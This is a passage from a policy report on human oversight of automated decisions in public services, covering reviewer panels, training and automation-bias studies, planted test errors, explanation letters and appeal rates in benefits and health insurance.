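| Technical experts | Plausible, but none of these studies tested it | Not tested separately | High salaries or fees |
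| Independence from the organisation | Plausible, but none of these studies tested it | Pan and colleagues' participants seldom mentioned it | Fees, security checks, time to learn the system |
| Diverse members | Some: in face matching, one examiner plus an algorithm beat two examiners | Political balance helped lay juries in the study by Martel and colleagues | Slower recruitment and more disagreements to settle |
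| Seats for affected groups | Plausible, but none of these studies tested it | Only indirect, from lay juries | Pay, training and protecting confidential files |

### Which rules should tighten as impact rises

None of these studies compared decisions with different levels of impact, so the argument for stricter membership rules depends on what each rule is likely to prevent. Anyone who reviews individual cases should at least have subject expertise, even when the decision concerns a small benefit supplement. A reviewer who doesn't understand the benefit will probably add mistakes at any level of impact.

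The case for a stricter rule is strongest for independence. An organisation that has wrongly taken away people's homes or liberty faces large claims and public anger if it admits the fault, so its employees may be under more pressure to overlook it. The in-house lawyer's warning in the Dutch childcare case had little effect because her superiors could ignore it. For systems with such serious effects, somebody outside the organisation should choose at least some members, and those members should be able to publish their findings without the organisation's permission.

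Outsiders can serve on the supervisory body without being paid to read every benefit file, which would take 1,670 hours a year. Three outsiders could each spend six eight-hour days a year on the system as a whole, for a total of 144 hours. Reading 400 randomly chosen files would take them another 67 hours between them. Together, these tasks would take about an eighth of the time needed to read every file. However, outsiders who see only a sample can't protect every claimant before benefit payments stop.

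Fixed terms also become more valuable when the stakes are high, but short terms waste expertise. If a new member needs three months to learn the system, learning takes up a quarter of a one-year term but only a twelfth of a three-year term. With three members on three-year terms, the city could replace one each year and always keep two who know the system.

Technical expertise should also increase with impact, mainly at the system level. A small city might not be able to employ a statistician to look for unequal error rates, but several cities that use the same product could share one. Each city would still need its own subject experts, because rules and claimants differ from city to city.

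The case for giving affected groups seats is strongest when people could lose something they can't get back, since their appeals may come too late. The city should pay and train these members and ask them to examine the system's rules, letters and patterns of error. One person can't represent everybody, because a seasonal worker and a disabled parent may face different problems. A single representative on a panel of five can also lose every vote. The city could give that member the right to put a problem on the agenda and receive a written answer, which would take a few hours of staff time and make the problem harder to ignore.

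## Does training make reviewers better at catching errors?

Whoever sits on the supervisory body will probably take some training first, since Canada's directive, the EU's AI Act and the American memorandum all require it in some form. In a benefits office, "training" could mean any of four things:

- General AI literacy covers what AI systems can do, how they fail and why people trust them too much. It should make caseworkers more critical of any system.
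- Knowledge of one system's limits covers where the office's own software goes wrong, for example by counting one-off transfers as income. Caseworkers should then know which files to read closely.
- Practice on known failures gives caseworkers files that the system got wrong and tells them afterwards which errors they missed.
- Professional training covers the subject itself, such as benefits law and medical evidence, so that caseworkers can work out the right answer without the system.

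Any of these could make reviewers more suspicious without making them better at telling wrong proposals from right ones. The reviewer in the benefits example catches 40% of the 500 wrong proposals and overturns 5% of the 9,500 right ones. If a course raised those rates to 50% and 6%, the reviewer would stop 50 more wrongful withdrawals but add 95 wrongful overrides. The course would still be worthwhile if a wrongful withdrawal were more than 1.9 times as bad as a wrongful override. But a city that measured only the catch rate would overestimate the course's value.

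### General AI literacy

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. In the summer of 2025, the doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the model's real advice, and half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Doctors with the real advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

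The doctors could choose whether to use the model, and about 70% of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. It is discouraging that they were still so vulnerable to its errors after a 20-hour course, which is longer than most benefits offices would offer. But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done even worse without the course.

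*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another 2025 trial of doctors with AI training, states that it is unknown whether such training improves diagnoses. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites work suggesting that AI helps doctors more when they have had AI literacy training. Even if that is right, the trained doctors may have learned to use good advice better without getting any better at spotting bad advice.

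Telling people to be critical assumes that they can recognise when an AI has misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) studied 185 medical students. After using AI, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They seem to have known that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether their answers had improved.

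### Warnings compared with practice

Adding a warning about a particular system to a manual or briefing costs almost nothing, but the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not make reviewers better at catching errors.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared warning people that a software aid can fail with also letting them experience failures in practice. They analysed results from 23 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected. For the others, the aid worked perfectly during practice.

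In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it began to fail:

| What the students did | Warning only | Warning and practice on missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed a false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning had little effect until the aid had failed once. After that, the students did almost as well as those who had practised. Those who had practised therefore learned from practice what the others learned only by missing a real fault. In a benefits office, missing a fault could mean that a family loses its rent money.

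But the training helped only with the type of failure the students had practised on. Students who had practised on missed alarms looked at the system's data more often while no alarm was sounding, at about 19 requests a minute compared with 14, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which people who had practised on false diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but were no more watchful between alarms. A benefits office should therefore include every main type of failure in its exercises. Caseworkers who have practised only on wrongly proposed withdrawals may not notice when the system fails to flag somebody who is owed more money.

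In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) used a similar simulation with 88 engineering students, and this time the early failure was the same kind as the later one. Half the students received a false diagnosis at the start of the session. When all the students received one at the end, 4.5% of those who had already seen one followed it, compared with 20.4% of the others. Everyone had instructions to cross-check every diagnosis.

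Eleven students followed the final false diagnosis. Five of them had opened all the data they needed to see that it was wrong, but four of those five seem to have had little or no awareness of what they were looking at. Similarly, some students uncovered every part of a circuit board and still missed its defects. Practice can get people to open the right documents more often, but they may still not take in the contents.

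*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These experiments are compatible with that conclusion, since they suggest only that practice can reduce the bias. However, none of them involved benefits caseworkers, recruiters or judges. The students worked on an unfamiliar task for a few hours and encountered at most a few dozen faults. A caseworker who has handled claims for ten years may have firmer habits, which an afternoon of exercises might not change.

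### Professional training and experience

Someone who knows a subject well can judge an output without relying on the system's account of it. Face matching is a useful test of this because researchers know the right answers. Australian passport officers use face recognition software to find applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The software picks the most similar photographs from its database, and an officer decides whether any show the applicant.

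In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) built a test from real passport applications. Each case had eight photographs to compare with the applicant's, and the applicant was among the eight in half the cases.

| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public, untrained | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers with limited training | 24 | 48.1% |
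| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Anyone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% without catching any fraud. The passport officers had worked there for 8.2 years on average, and staff who used the software made about 60 such checks a day. Longer-serving officers were no more accurate. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, had already found that officers who compared photographs with people standing in front of them accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones, and that the more accurate officers did not have more experience or training.

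The examiners' lead of about 20 percentage points shows that some people can do this work much better than others. The examiners picked the wrong face less often, but they were as likely as everyone else to overlook the applicant's photograph altogether. The size of the lead is uncertain because there were only seven examiners. Its cause is also uncertain. The examiners had more training than the officers, but they also worked alongside other specialists and could discuss cases with them, and people with a talent for faces may have been more likely to take the job and stay in it.

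Courses alone probably don't explain this. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) tested people before and after four courses that police, passport and other agencies use, and compared them with people who took unrelated or ineffective training.

| Course | Trainees | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses of one hour each | 60 students | None found |
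| Half a day in person | 204 government staff | None found |
| Three days in person | 32 police officers and civilian staff | Small gains on two tests with clear photographs, none on images like those in real cases |

On the realistic images, staff who had taken the three-day course were right 72% of the time, compared with 71% for the untrained students. Low-quality images may not show enough detail for the course's method to work.

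All eleven face-matching courses that Towler and colleagues reviewed included practical exercises with feedback, yet practice helped the spacecraft operators and not the face-matching trainees. The operators probably already knew how to find a fault and only had to be persuaded to look. The trainees were already looking as hard as they could at something very difficult to see. Benefits reviewers need both to be persuaded to look and to learn to recognise errors that are hard to see. A short exercise might teach them to open the bank statement before approving a withdrawal, but learning to recognise that a medical report contradicts the system's conclusion could take years of work with such reports.

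Long professional training gives reviewers some protection against a system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

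| Radiologists | Usual accuracy | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally good under normal conditions, so an ordinary skill test would not have shown who could resist bad advice. Very experienced radiologists resisted it much better but still lost almost half their usual accuracy. The errors were also far more frequent than in a good commercial product, so radiologists using one might be either less suspicious or less practised at spotting mistakes.

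### Changing the task

Training tries to change how reviewers behave weeks or months later, but an office could also change what happens while they are deciding, for example by hiding the AI system's proposal until they have recorded their own view. Psychologists call such features cognitive forcing functions because they make people stop and think. Medical studies cited in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggest that these features improve diagnoses more than lessons about bias do.

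Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions on 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right about 75% of the time, recommended a replacement and explained it. Some participants saw the recommendation immediately. Under the forcing designs, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the AI's recommendation. The table gives the share who correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates:

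| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI recommendation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| AI recommendation with a forcing design | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Accuracy across all meals was nearly the same with and without forcing, so people who had to think harder probably also rejected a few more good recommendations. For a benefits office, this trade-off makes more sense when wrongly withdrawing benefits would do serious harm.

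The three forcing designs did about equally well, so an office could probably choose the cheapest. But people tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they liked and trusted the design more, so an office that let its staff choose might end up with the least effective design. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thinking to solve the whole task, including choosing a replacement, but did not significantly help others do so.

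Another approach is to show reviewers where to concentrate. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and accuracy rating for each piece of advice. Three other language models supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

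All 72 doctors had AI training, so the signals evidently added something that training had not provided. However, an error that all the models shared would still get a green light.

A lighter caseload might help by giving reviewers time to use what they have learned. The participants in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had marked, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline marks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not sustain close attention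 for hours.

None of this shows how many more errors reviewers would catch if they had fewer files. Doubling the reading time from 10 to 20 minutes a file would add 1,670 hours a year to the city's review work. A second reviewer who could overturn proposals alone would prevent one extra wrongful withdrawal for every 13 hours of reading. To match that rate, the extra reading time would have to raise the single reviewer's catch rate from 40% to about 66%. Even with a smaller gain, longer reading might be the better choice if it also reduced wrongful overrides, which a second reviewer would nearly double.

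### Planted errors

Every day, airport software adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of real passengers' bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted them. This keeps screeners looking for threats they might otherwise never see. The planted errors in the EDPS checklist serve the same purpose for people who supervise automated decisions.

A benefits office could take old files with known answers, change the names and dates, and mix them with the reviewer's normal work. It would have to make sure that these files couldn't trigger a letter or payment change. If it planted four wrong proposals and four correct ones a week, it would have 200 of each after 50 weeks. At ten minutes a file, these would take the reviewer about 67 hours, or 4% of their reading time.

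The results give the city estimates of the reviewer's catch rate and rate of wrongful overrides. From the catch rate, it can also estimate how many real errors got through. Suppose staff investigate all 675 proposals that the reviewer overturned and confirm that 200 were wrong. If *k* is the number of confirmed errors and *c* the catch rate on planted errors:

Estimated errors missed = *k* × (1 − *c*) ÷ *c*

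If the reviewer caught 80 of 200 planted errors, *c* is 0.4 and the estimate is 300 wrongful withdrawals. With the usual 95% margin of error on the catch rate, the estimate ranges from about 230 to 400. That range is wide, but the city would still learn that hundreds of households had probably lost money wrongly, including people who never appealed.

The estimate depends on planting realistic errors. In the earlier example with hidden errors, the reviewer catches 80% of the 250 visible errors and none of the other 250. If the city planted only visible errors, it would measure a catch rate of 80% and conclude that the reviewer had missed 50 wrongful withdrawals, when the true number was 300. The city can reduce this problem by copying errors from successful appeals and from random checks in which staff telephone claimants, since those checks find errors that don't show in the paperwork.

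The frequency of errors in a test matters too. White and colleagues put the applicant's photograph in half of the cases in their 2015 test, but they cite an estimate that only about 1 in 400 real passport applications is fraudulent. They also cite laboratory research in which people were worse at detecting mismatches when mismatches were rare. A test in which half the files are wrong could therefore make reviewers look better than they are in their normal work. Spreading four errors over a week of about 200 real files avoids this, because it raises the share of wrong proposals only from 5% to about 7%.

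Planted errors also give caseworkers feedback they rarely get from real files, because the office can explain a missed error the same day. This will become more useful as AI systems improve and reviewers see fewer real errors. But if managers use the results mainly to punish people, reviewers may protect themselves by overturning anything doubtful, which would raise both the catch rate and the number of wrongful overrides.

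### Loss of skill and refresher training

A caseworker who only checks proposals no longer practises working out a claim from scratch. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* lists deskilling among the unintended effects of AI-based automation. Deskilling could gradually weaken oversight even if the office never changed its rules, because reviewers would lose the knowledge they need to disagree with the system, and new staff might never acquire it.

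The EDPS recommends periodically testing reviewers without the system, but these tests would reveal such a decline only if they include enough files. For someone who normally gets 80% of files right, a test of 20 files has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so it would detect only a severe decline. A test of 100 files would reduce the margin to about 8 points but take 17 hours. Reviewers would use the same skills every day if they recorded a decision before seeing the AI's proposal, although this takes longer than checking a proposal. The EDPS also suggests rotating operators between tasks so that checking does not become automatic.

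Less is known about how often reviewers need refresher training. Reichenbach and colleagues found that an early failure protected people about equally well after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, but the longest session lasted only two hours, so an annual schedule is a guess. An office that plants errors could instead schedule training when reviewers catch fewer of them, and after any update that changes how the system fails.

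### Does completing a course show competence?

Laws tend to strengthen training by requiring more of it and better records, as Canada's directive did in 2023 when it moved from documentation to verified courses. These steps are useful because reviewers need a manual to learn how to stop the system, and a training record can protect a caseworker who is blamed by managers for an error nobody taught them to recognise.

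The ladder, though, doesn't measure whether reviewers get better at catching errors. Documentation works much like the warning in the spacecraft experiment, which left 80% of students unprepared for the first missed alarm. A course can do better, but the half-day course in face comparison had no measurable effect on accuracy. More than half of the trainees had received such training before, but the course didn't help the newcomers either. Repeating a course like that every year would take up staff time without helping reviewers catch more errors.

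A completion record shows only that someone attended. Of the trainees on the half-day course, 93% believed that it had made them more accurate, so a satisfaction survey would have suggested that it was a success. According to Towler and colleagues, many organisations still treat attendance as evidence of competence, and courts accept training as evidence of expertise. Such courses may do harm if they make people more confident in judgements that are no better than before.

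A test on realistic files would be better evidence, if it contains enough errors. Suppose an office requires reviewers to catch 60% of the errors in a test. If the test contains ten errors, a reviewer who normally catches only 40% has a 17% chance of passing by luck. With 50 errors, that chance falls below 1%, while a reviewer who normally catches 70% has about a 95% chance of passing. The test would also need a limit on wrongful overrides, or a reviewer could pass by overriding every decision.

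Tests could also help an office choose its reviewers. Passport officers' scores in the 2015 study ranged from 20% to 85%. White and colleagues propose selecting staff by their performance on such tasks, and expect this to bring substantial gains at little cost. An office with 20 caseworkers might catch more errors by having its five best scorers do the reviews than by sending all 20 on another course.

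Testing reviewers on planted errors and correct proposals would fit Article 26(2) of the AI Act, which requires competence as well as training. Langer and colleagues include detecting and overriding wrong outputs among the measures of effective oversight. Once the article applies, an inspector could ask a benefits office for each reviewer's test results and treat course certificates as proof only that the training took place.

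## What does informing affected people achieve?

A caseworker who has passed a demanding test can still approve the wrongful withdrawal of a benefit if only the claimant knows that her "income" was a loan from her sister. Supporters of notices and explanations expect them to lead people like her to challenge wrong decisions and get them corrected, and to make decisions seem fairer. An organisation can make its decisions seem fairer without correcting any of them, so each effect needs its own evidence.

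### Whether decisions seem fairer

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to judge how a bank had treated Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application it had refused. The researchers randomly varied four parts of the story. Some participants read an explanation that gave the weight of each factor and the changes that would have led to approval. Some learned that a bank employee checked cases where the AI system had low confidence. Kim either could not appeal, could object and send new information to the original decision-maker, or could ask a different person to make a new decision from the same information. Kim wanted the money either to buy a house or to go on holiday.

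Explanations made participants much more likely to think that the bank had informed Kim properly, and both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem fairer. Both effects were large by convention (partial η² of 0.22 for explanations and 0.14 for appeals). The bank employee made no detectable difference. Unlike the civil servant in the Amsterdam experiment, the employee did not decide every case.

The stakes did not change any of these effects. Participants rated the stakes of the house loan at 1.70 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.38 for the holiday loan, but the data were about seven times as likely if the effects were the same for both loans as if they differed. On this evidence, an organisation that wants people to feel fairly treated has no reason to save its explanations for serious decisions. However, neither scenario involved somebody losing a home or an income they already had,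 and participants were judging a decision to refuse a stranger a loan.

Participants also thought an appeal gave Kim less of a say than the overall ratings suggest. They rated Kim's ability to express a view at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could object with new information, and −0.65 when a different person would decide. They rated Kim's influence over the result below −1 in every version.

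An earlier experiment on social media moderation was more discouraging. As Yurrita and colleagues recount, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2020 that none of the appeal designs they tried made decisions seem fairer than having no appeal at all. One possible reason is that an appeal against a single decision can't settle objections to the system's goals or the use of automation, which research on moderation suggests people may also want to challenge. In a preliminary study for the loan experiment, 28 of 58 people said they would contest the factors or their weights, and 10 said they would contest the use of AI.

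### What people want from a review

Conjoint experiments can show what people would give up to get a particular procedure, which ratings of one procedure at a time do not. Participants choose repeatedly between options that differ on several features, and researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

Lyons and colleagues used this method in 2022 to compare reviews of a refused loan, varying who reviewed the decision, how the person could take part and how long it took. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports that the type of review and its speed mattered more to people than who carried it out. A city that can afford only one improvement might therefore please more claimants by answering appeals in two weeks than by having a more senior official answer them in three months.

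People generally prefer a human reviewer to an algorithm. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) found in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that this preference is stronger among people who want more control over their lives. Contact with the reviewer mattered because it gave people a chance to influence the result and make sure the reviewer understood them, which they don't get if the reviewer only reads their file.

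Wang and colleagues ran a larger conjoint experiment on hiring. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each between two hiring systems. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that people would choose a system:

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
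| A person makes the final decision, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| A person reviews a rejection if the applicant appeals | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

People valued an appeal about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out a change of more than three percentage points. This suggests that they didn't want appeals mainly to correct mistakes, because then they would have valued them more when the system made more mistakes.

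Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people value an appeal partly for its own sake, perhaps because it shows respect, but other readings are possible. Participants were told only that a review was available, so they may have doubted that a company with a 30% error rate would run a good one. The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeals in them required no time or effort from applicants.

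### Whether an explanation helps someone find the error

An explanation can be true and clear but useless for an appeal. Organisations often use counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have produced a different result, such as "we would have approved the loan if your income were $5,000 higher". Software usually generates them by searching for a small change to the person's data that would reverse the decision.

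That change may not involve the incorrect entry. The benefits office could truthfully tell the claimant that she would have kept her payments if her rent had been €300 higher, and she would learn nothing about the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) argues that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. They suit recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better decision next time, but someone who contests a decision wants to show that the organisation should not have made it.

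*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about several common explanation methods. One ground it lists for reversing a decision is that information about the person was wrong and correcting it would change the decision. To use that ground, the claimant needs to see the entry that counts her sister's €2,000 as income.

People may not know which explanation would help them. When Yurrita and colleagues asked the 58 people in their preliminary study which explanations would best support an appeal, the most popular answer combined a counterfactual with the influence of each factor. But the study didn't then ask anyone to use that combination to find an error. To learn whether the explanation works, researchers would have to plant a mistake in a decision and count how many people notice it, which is much harder than measuring which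 explanation people like.

Court records suggest that people who challenge a decision need evidence about the system more than a detailed explanation. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. People who obtained at least some evidence about the system's inputs, outputs or logic won or got a substantial settlement in 101 of 109 cases, compared with 1 of 11 for those who obtained none. The quality of the organisation's explanation made no visible difference. Among people with evidence, about 94% succeeded whether they had received a detailed explanation or none, while all four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

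These figures overstate how much evidence helps. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case may both persuade a judge to order disclosure and go on to win. Stewart coded all the cases alone and counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to do. Stewart accepts that the data can't show cause and effect. Still, the four failures illustrate a real problem, because someone who learns only that her risk score was 0.73 can't check whether the office calculated it correctly.

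Stewart would let people put their own questions to the system, as would Huang and Grote. In Stewart's version, someone could submit up to 50 altered copies of their data and see how the result changed. A rejected job applicant aged 58 might find that changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raised her score from 0.42 to 0.71, above the pass mark of 0.60. The employer would then have to justify the difference. An organisation could cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, so Stewart would have regulators run unannounced checks.

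A copy of her records would help the claimant with the loan more than this tool would, because she can't try removing the €2,000 until she knows it is there. The tool is more useful when the data is right but the system handles it badly.

### Whether clearer letters lead to more appeals

The best way to find out whether a letter leads people to appeal is to send people different letters at random. The Behavioural Insights Team (2024) did part of this for Nevada's unemployment office, in an online trial that compared the office's existing decision letter with a plain-language version, a version that added design features, and one that also added a friendly tone. The plain-language letter did best. A city could copy this cheaply, and might not need to make its letters sound warmer. But the trial aimed to improve understanding, so it does not show whether people who understand a refusal are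 more likely to challenge it.

A much larger American trial did measure appeals. *Letters to denied disability applicants about employment support programs* (Office of Evaluation Sciences, 2019) describes how the Social Security Administration wrote to about 44,000 people it had refused disability benefits and compared them with another 44,000 who got no extra letter. Among people at the two earliest stages of the process, the letter did not change the share who appealed, and the Office could rule out a change of more than about one percentage point. Among people whom a judge had already refused, appeals rose by 2.3 percentage points.

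Those letters were about help with finding work and did not explain the refusal or how to challenge it, so they are weak evidence against clearer notices. They do show that a public body can randomise letters to tens of thousands of people and measure small changes in appeals. Neither trial tested what happens when a letter mentions AI.

A city could run the missing trial itself. Suppose it carries out all 10,000 proposed withdrawals in a year, as in the earlier appeals example, and sends half the households its current letter and half a clearer one. If the clearer letter raised the share of wrongly cut-off people who appeal from 30% to 45%, there would be about 102 successful appeals among households sent the clearer letter, compared with about 72 among the rest. The city would have only about a 60% chance of detecting this improvement after one year, and about a 90% chance after two.

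The city should count successful appeals as well as total appeals, because a good letter may persuade some people that the decision was right and spare them a pointless appeal. If the total stayed the same but more appeals succeeded, the letter would have worked.

Some people will need more than a letter. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with people who rent out their homes. The interviewees wanted to discuss the information with officials or outside advisers, get support from others in the same position, and know who was responsible for each part of the decision. A phone number for someone who can open the file may therefore help more than another page of explanation.

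### How many people appeal, and how many succeed

There are good administrative records on appeals in American health insurance, where an insurer often has to approve a treatment before a patient can have it. The published figures do not separate refusals that AI helped to make from other refusals, so they are evidence about appeals in general.

In 2024, insurers in Medicare Advantage, which provides private health plans for mostly older Americans, fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation. AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*, which summarises an analysis by the health-policy organisation KFF, reports that patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of these refusals and that 80.7% of the appeals succeeded. About 380,000 appeals therefore succeeded, while nobody challenged about 3.6 million refusals.

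The success rate can't be applied to the unchallenged refusals, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But even if only one in ten of those refusals was wrong, about 360,000 patients would have gone without treatment they were entitled to, almost as many as the appeals helped. These patients also had an advantage over most benefit claimants, because a doctor had already ordered the treatment and could support them.

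An appeal may succeed because a doctor included a missing test result, not because the insurer made a careless mistake. The claimant might similarly send proof of her sister's loan. Having to appeal may also delay necessary care and harm the patient's health, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*.

A second set of records covers 2025 and 14 large insurers with about 71 million members. The table combines refusal rates from American Academy of Pain Medicine's *Seniors Act and Medicare Advantage Prior Authorization* with success rates from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*:

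| Type of insurance | Ordinary requests refused | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (mostly for people on low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
| Federal marketplace plans (bought by individuals) | 18% | 43% |

The success rate for Medicare Advantage is lower than in 2024, but the two sets of figures come from different reports by insurers, so the rate may not have actually fallen. Appeals were rare in all three markets.

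The share of refusals that people appeal against can vary enormously between organisations. In 2022, people appealed against 10% of Medicare Advantage refusals on average, but 50.4% of refusals by the insurer Cigna, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage + prior authorizations*. The reason is not clear from these figures. Cigna's members may have had an easier route to an appeal, or the company may have refused different treatments or counted appeals differently.

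Better evidence on explanations may come soon. California Insider reports that, since January 2026, insurers have had to give specific reasons when they refuse a request. They must also publish their appeal and success rates every year. If specific reasons help patients, appeals should become more common or more successful in the 2026 figures. Other things will have changed too, so the comparison will be weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

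### When information reassures people about a wrong decision

An explanation that makes a decision seem fairer may discourage someone from challenging it. This is welcome if the decision was right, but if it was wrong, the claimant loses money she was owed and believes the decision was fairer than it was.

In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, cited by Wang and colleagues, people judged a procedure fairer if they could give their views, even when it was too late to change the decision. In the hiring experiment, letting a person make the final decision won almost as much support as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. A company with 1,000 qualified applicants could therefore gain almost as much support by having a manager make the final decisions, even if the manager changed no outcomes, as by preventing 200 wrongful rejections.

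The harm could be substantial. In the appeals example, 500 people wrongly lose their benefit, 30% of them appeal, and the city corrects 80% of those cases, or 120. Suppose the city adds the sentence "a member of staff has reviewed your case", and this lowers the share who appeal to 20%. If the member of staff approves whatever the system proposes, the city now corrects only 80 cases, and 40 more people wrongly go without their benefit. If the reviewer catches 40% of the errors, only 300 people wrongly lose their benefit instead of 500, and the review helps far more people than the sentence harms.

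However, human involvement does not always reassure people. Involving a bank employee in the 2023 loan experiment did not change how fair the procedure seemed to participants, and they rated it as slightly less consistent and more biased. None of these experiments measured whether people who felt better about a wrong decision were less likely to appeal. This risk is plausible but unproven, and a city could test for it by including the sentence about staff review in half of its letters and comparing appeal rates.

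Until somebody does, an organisation should mention a human reviewer only if it also says what that person did. A claimant who reads "A caseworker checked your bank statement but did not contact you" can work out what the caseworker could not have known. The letter could also give the results of earlier appeals. In the example, 144 of 625 appeals succeeded, and a claimant who knows that almost a quarter succeed may think it worth filling in the form.

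### What to tell people as the impact rises

The loan experiment gives no reason to explain serious decisions differently for the sake of appearances. The reason to do more as impact rises is that an error costs the person more and a late correction repairs less. Stewart grades access to evidence by field, with full access in areas such as housing, employment and credit and only general information about advertising. But a single benefits system can take away a small supplement or a family's rent money, so it makes more sense to grade by what the person stands to lose:

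| | Small loss that the office can quickly restore | Loss of income or a job | Loss of a home or liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | States that an AI system played a part, what it proposed, what staff checked and how to appeal | Has the same content, but arrives before the decision takes effect | Staff also confirm that the person has received and understood it |
| Explanation | Lists the facts that decided the case, the source of each fact and the rule, in plain language | Adds a copy of the records and says what evidence would change the result | Adds a way to test the system with corrected data, with an adviser's help |
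| Appeal route | A short form or a telephone call, a reviewer who can change the result, and a date for the answer | Adds a conversation with the reviewer before the loss takes effect | Adds a hearing and free representation before the loss takes effect |

The first column includes more than many organisations tell people, but most of it takes little enough work to give everyone. The office can reserve conversations, hearings and advisers for people who stand to lose most.

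The legal rights to notice and explanation leave much of this content unspecified, so an organisation would adopt it only by choice or under a more specific rule. It would also have to plan for emergencies. Police who detain someone after a face match can't hold a hearing first, but they can immediately tell the person that software suggested the match, show both photographs to a lawyer, and have someone who did not make the arrest compare the faces within hours.

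## Should impact on rights decide how much oversight a system gets?

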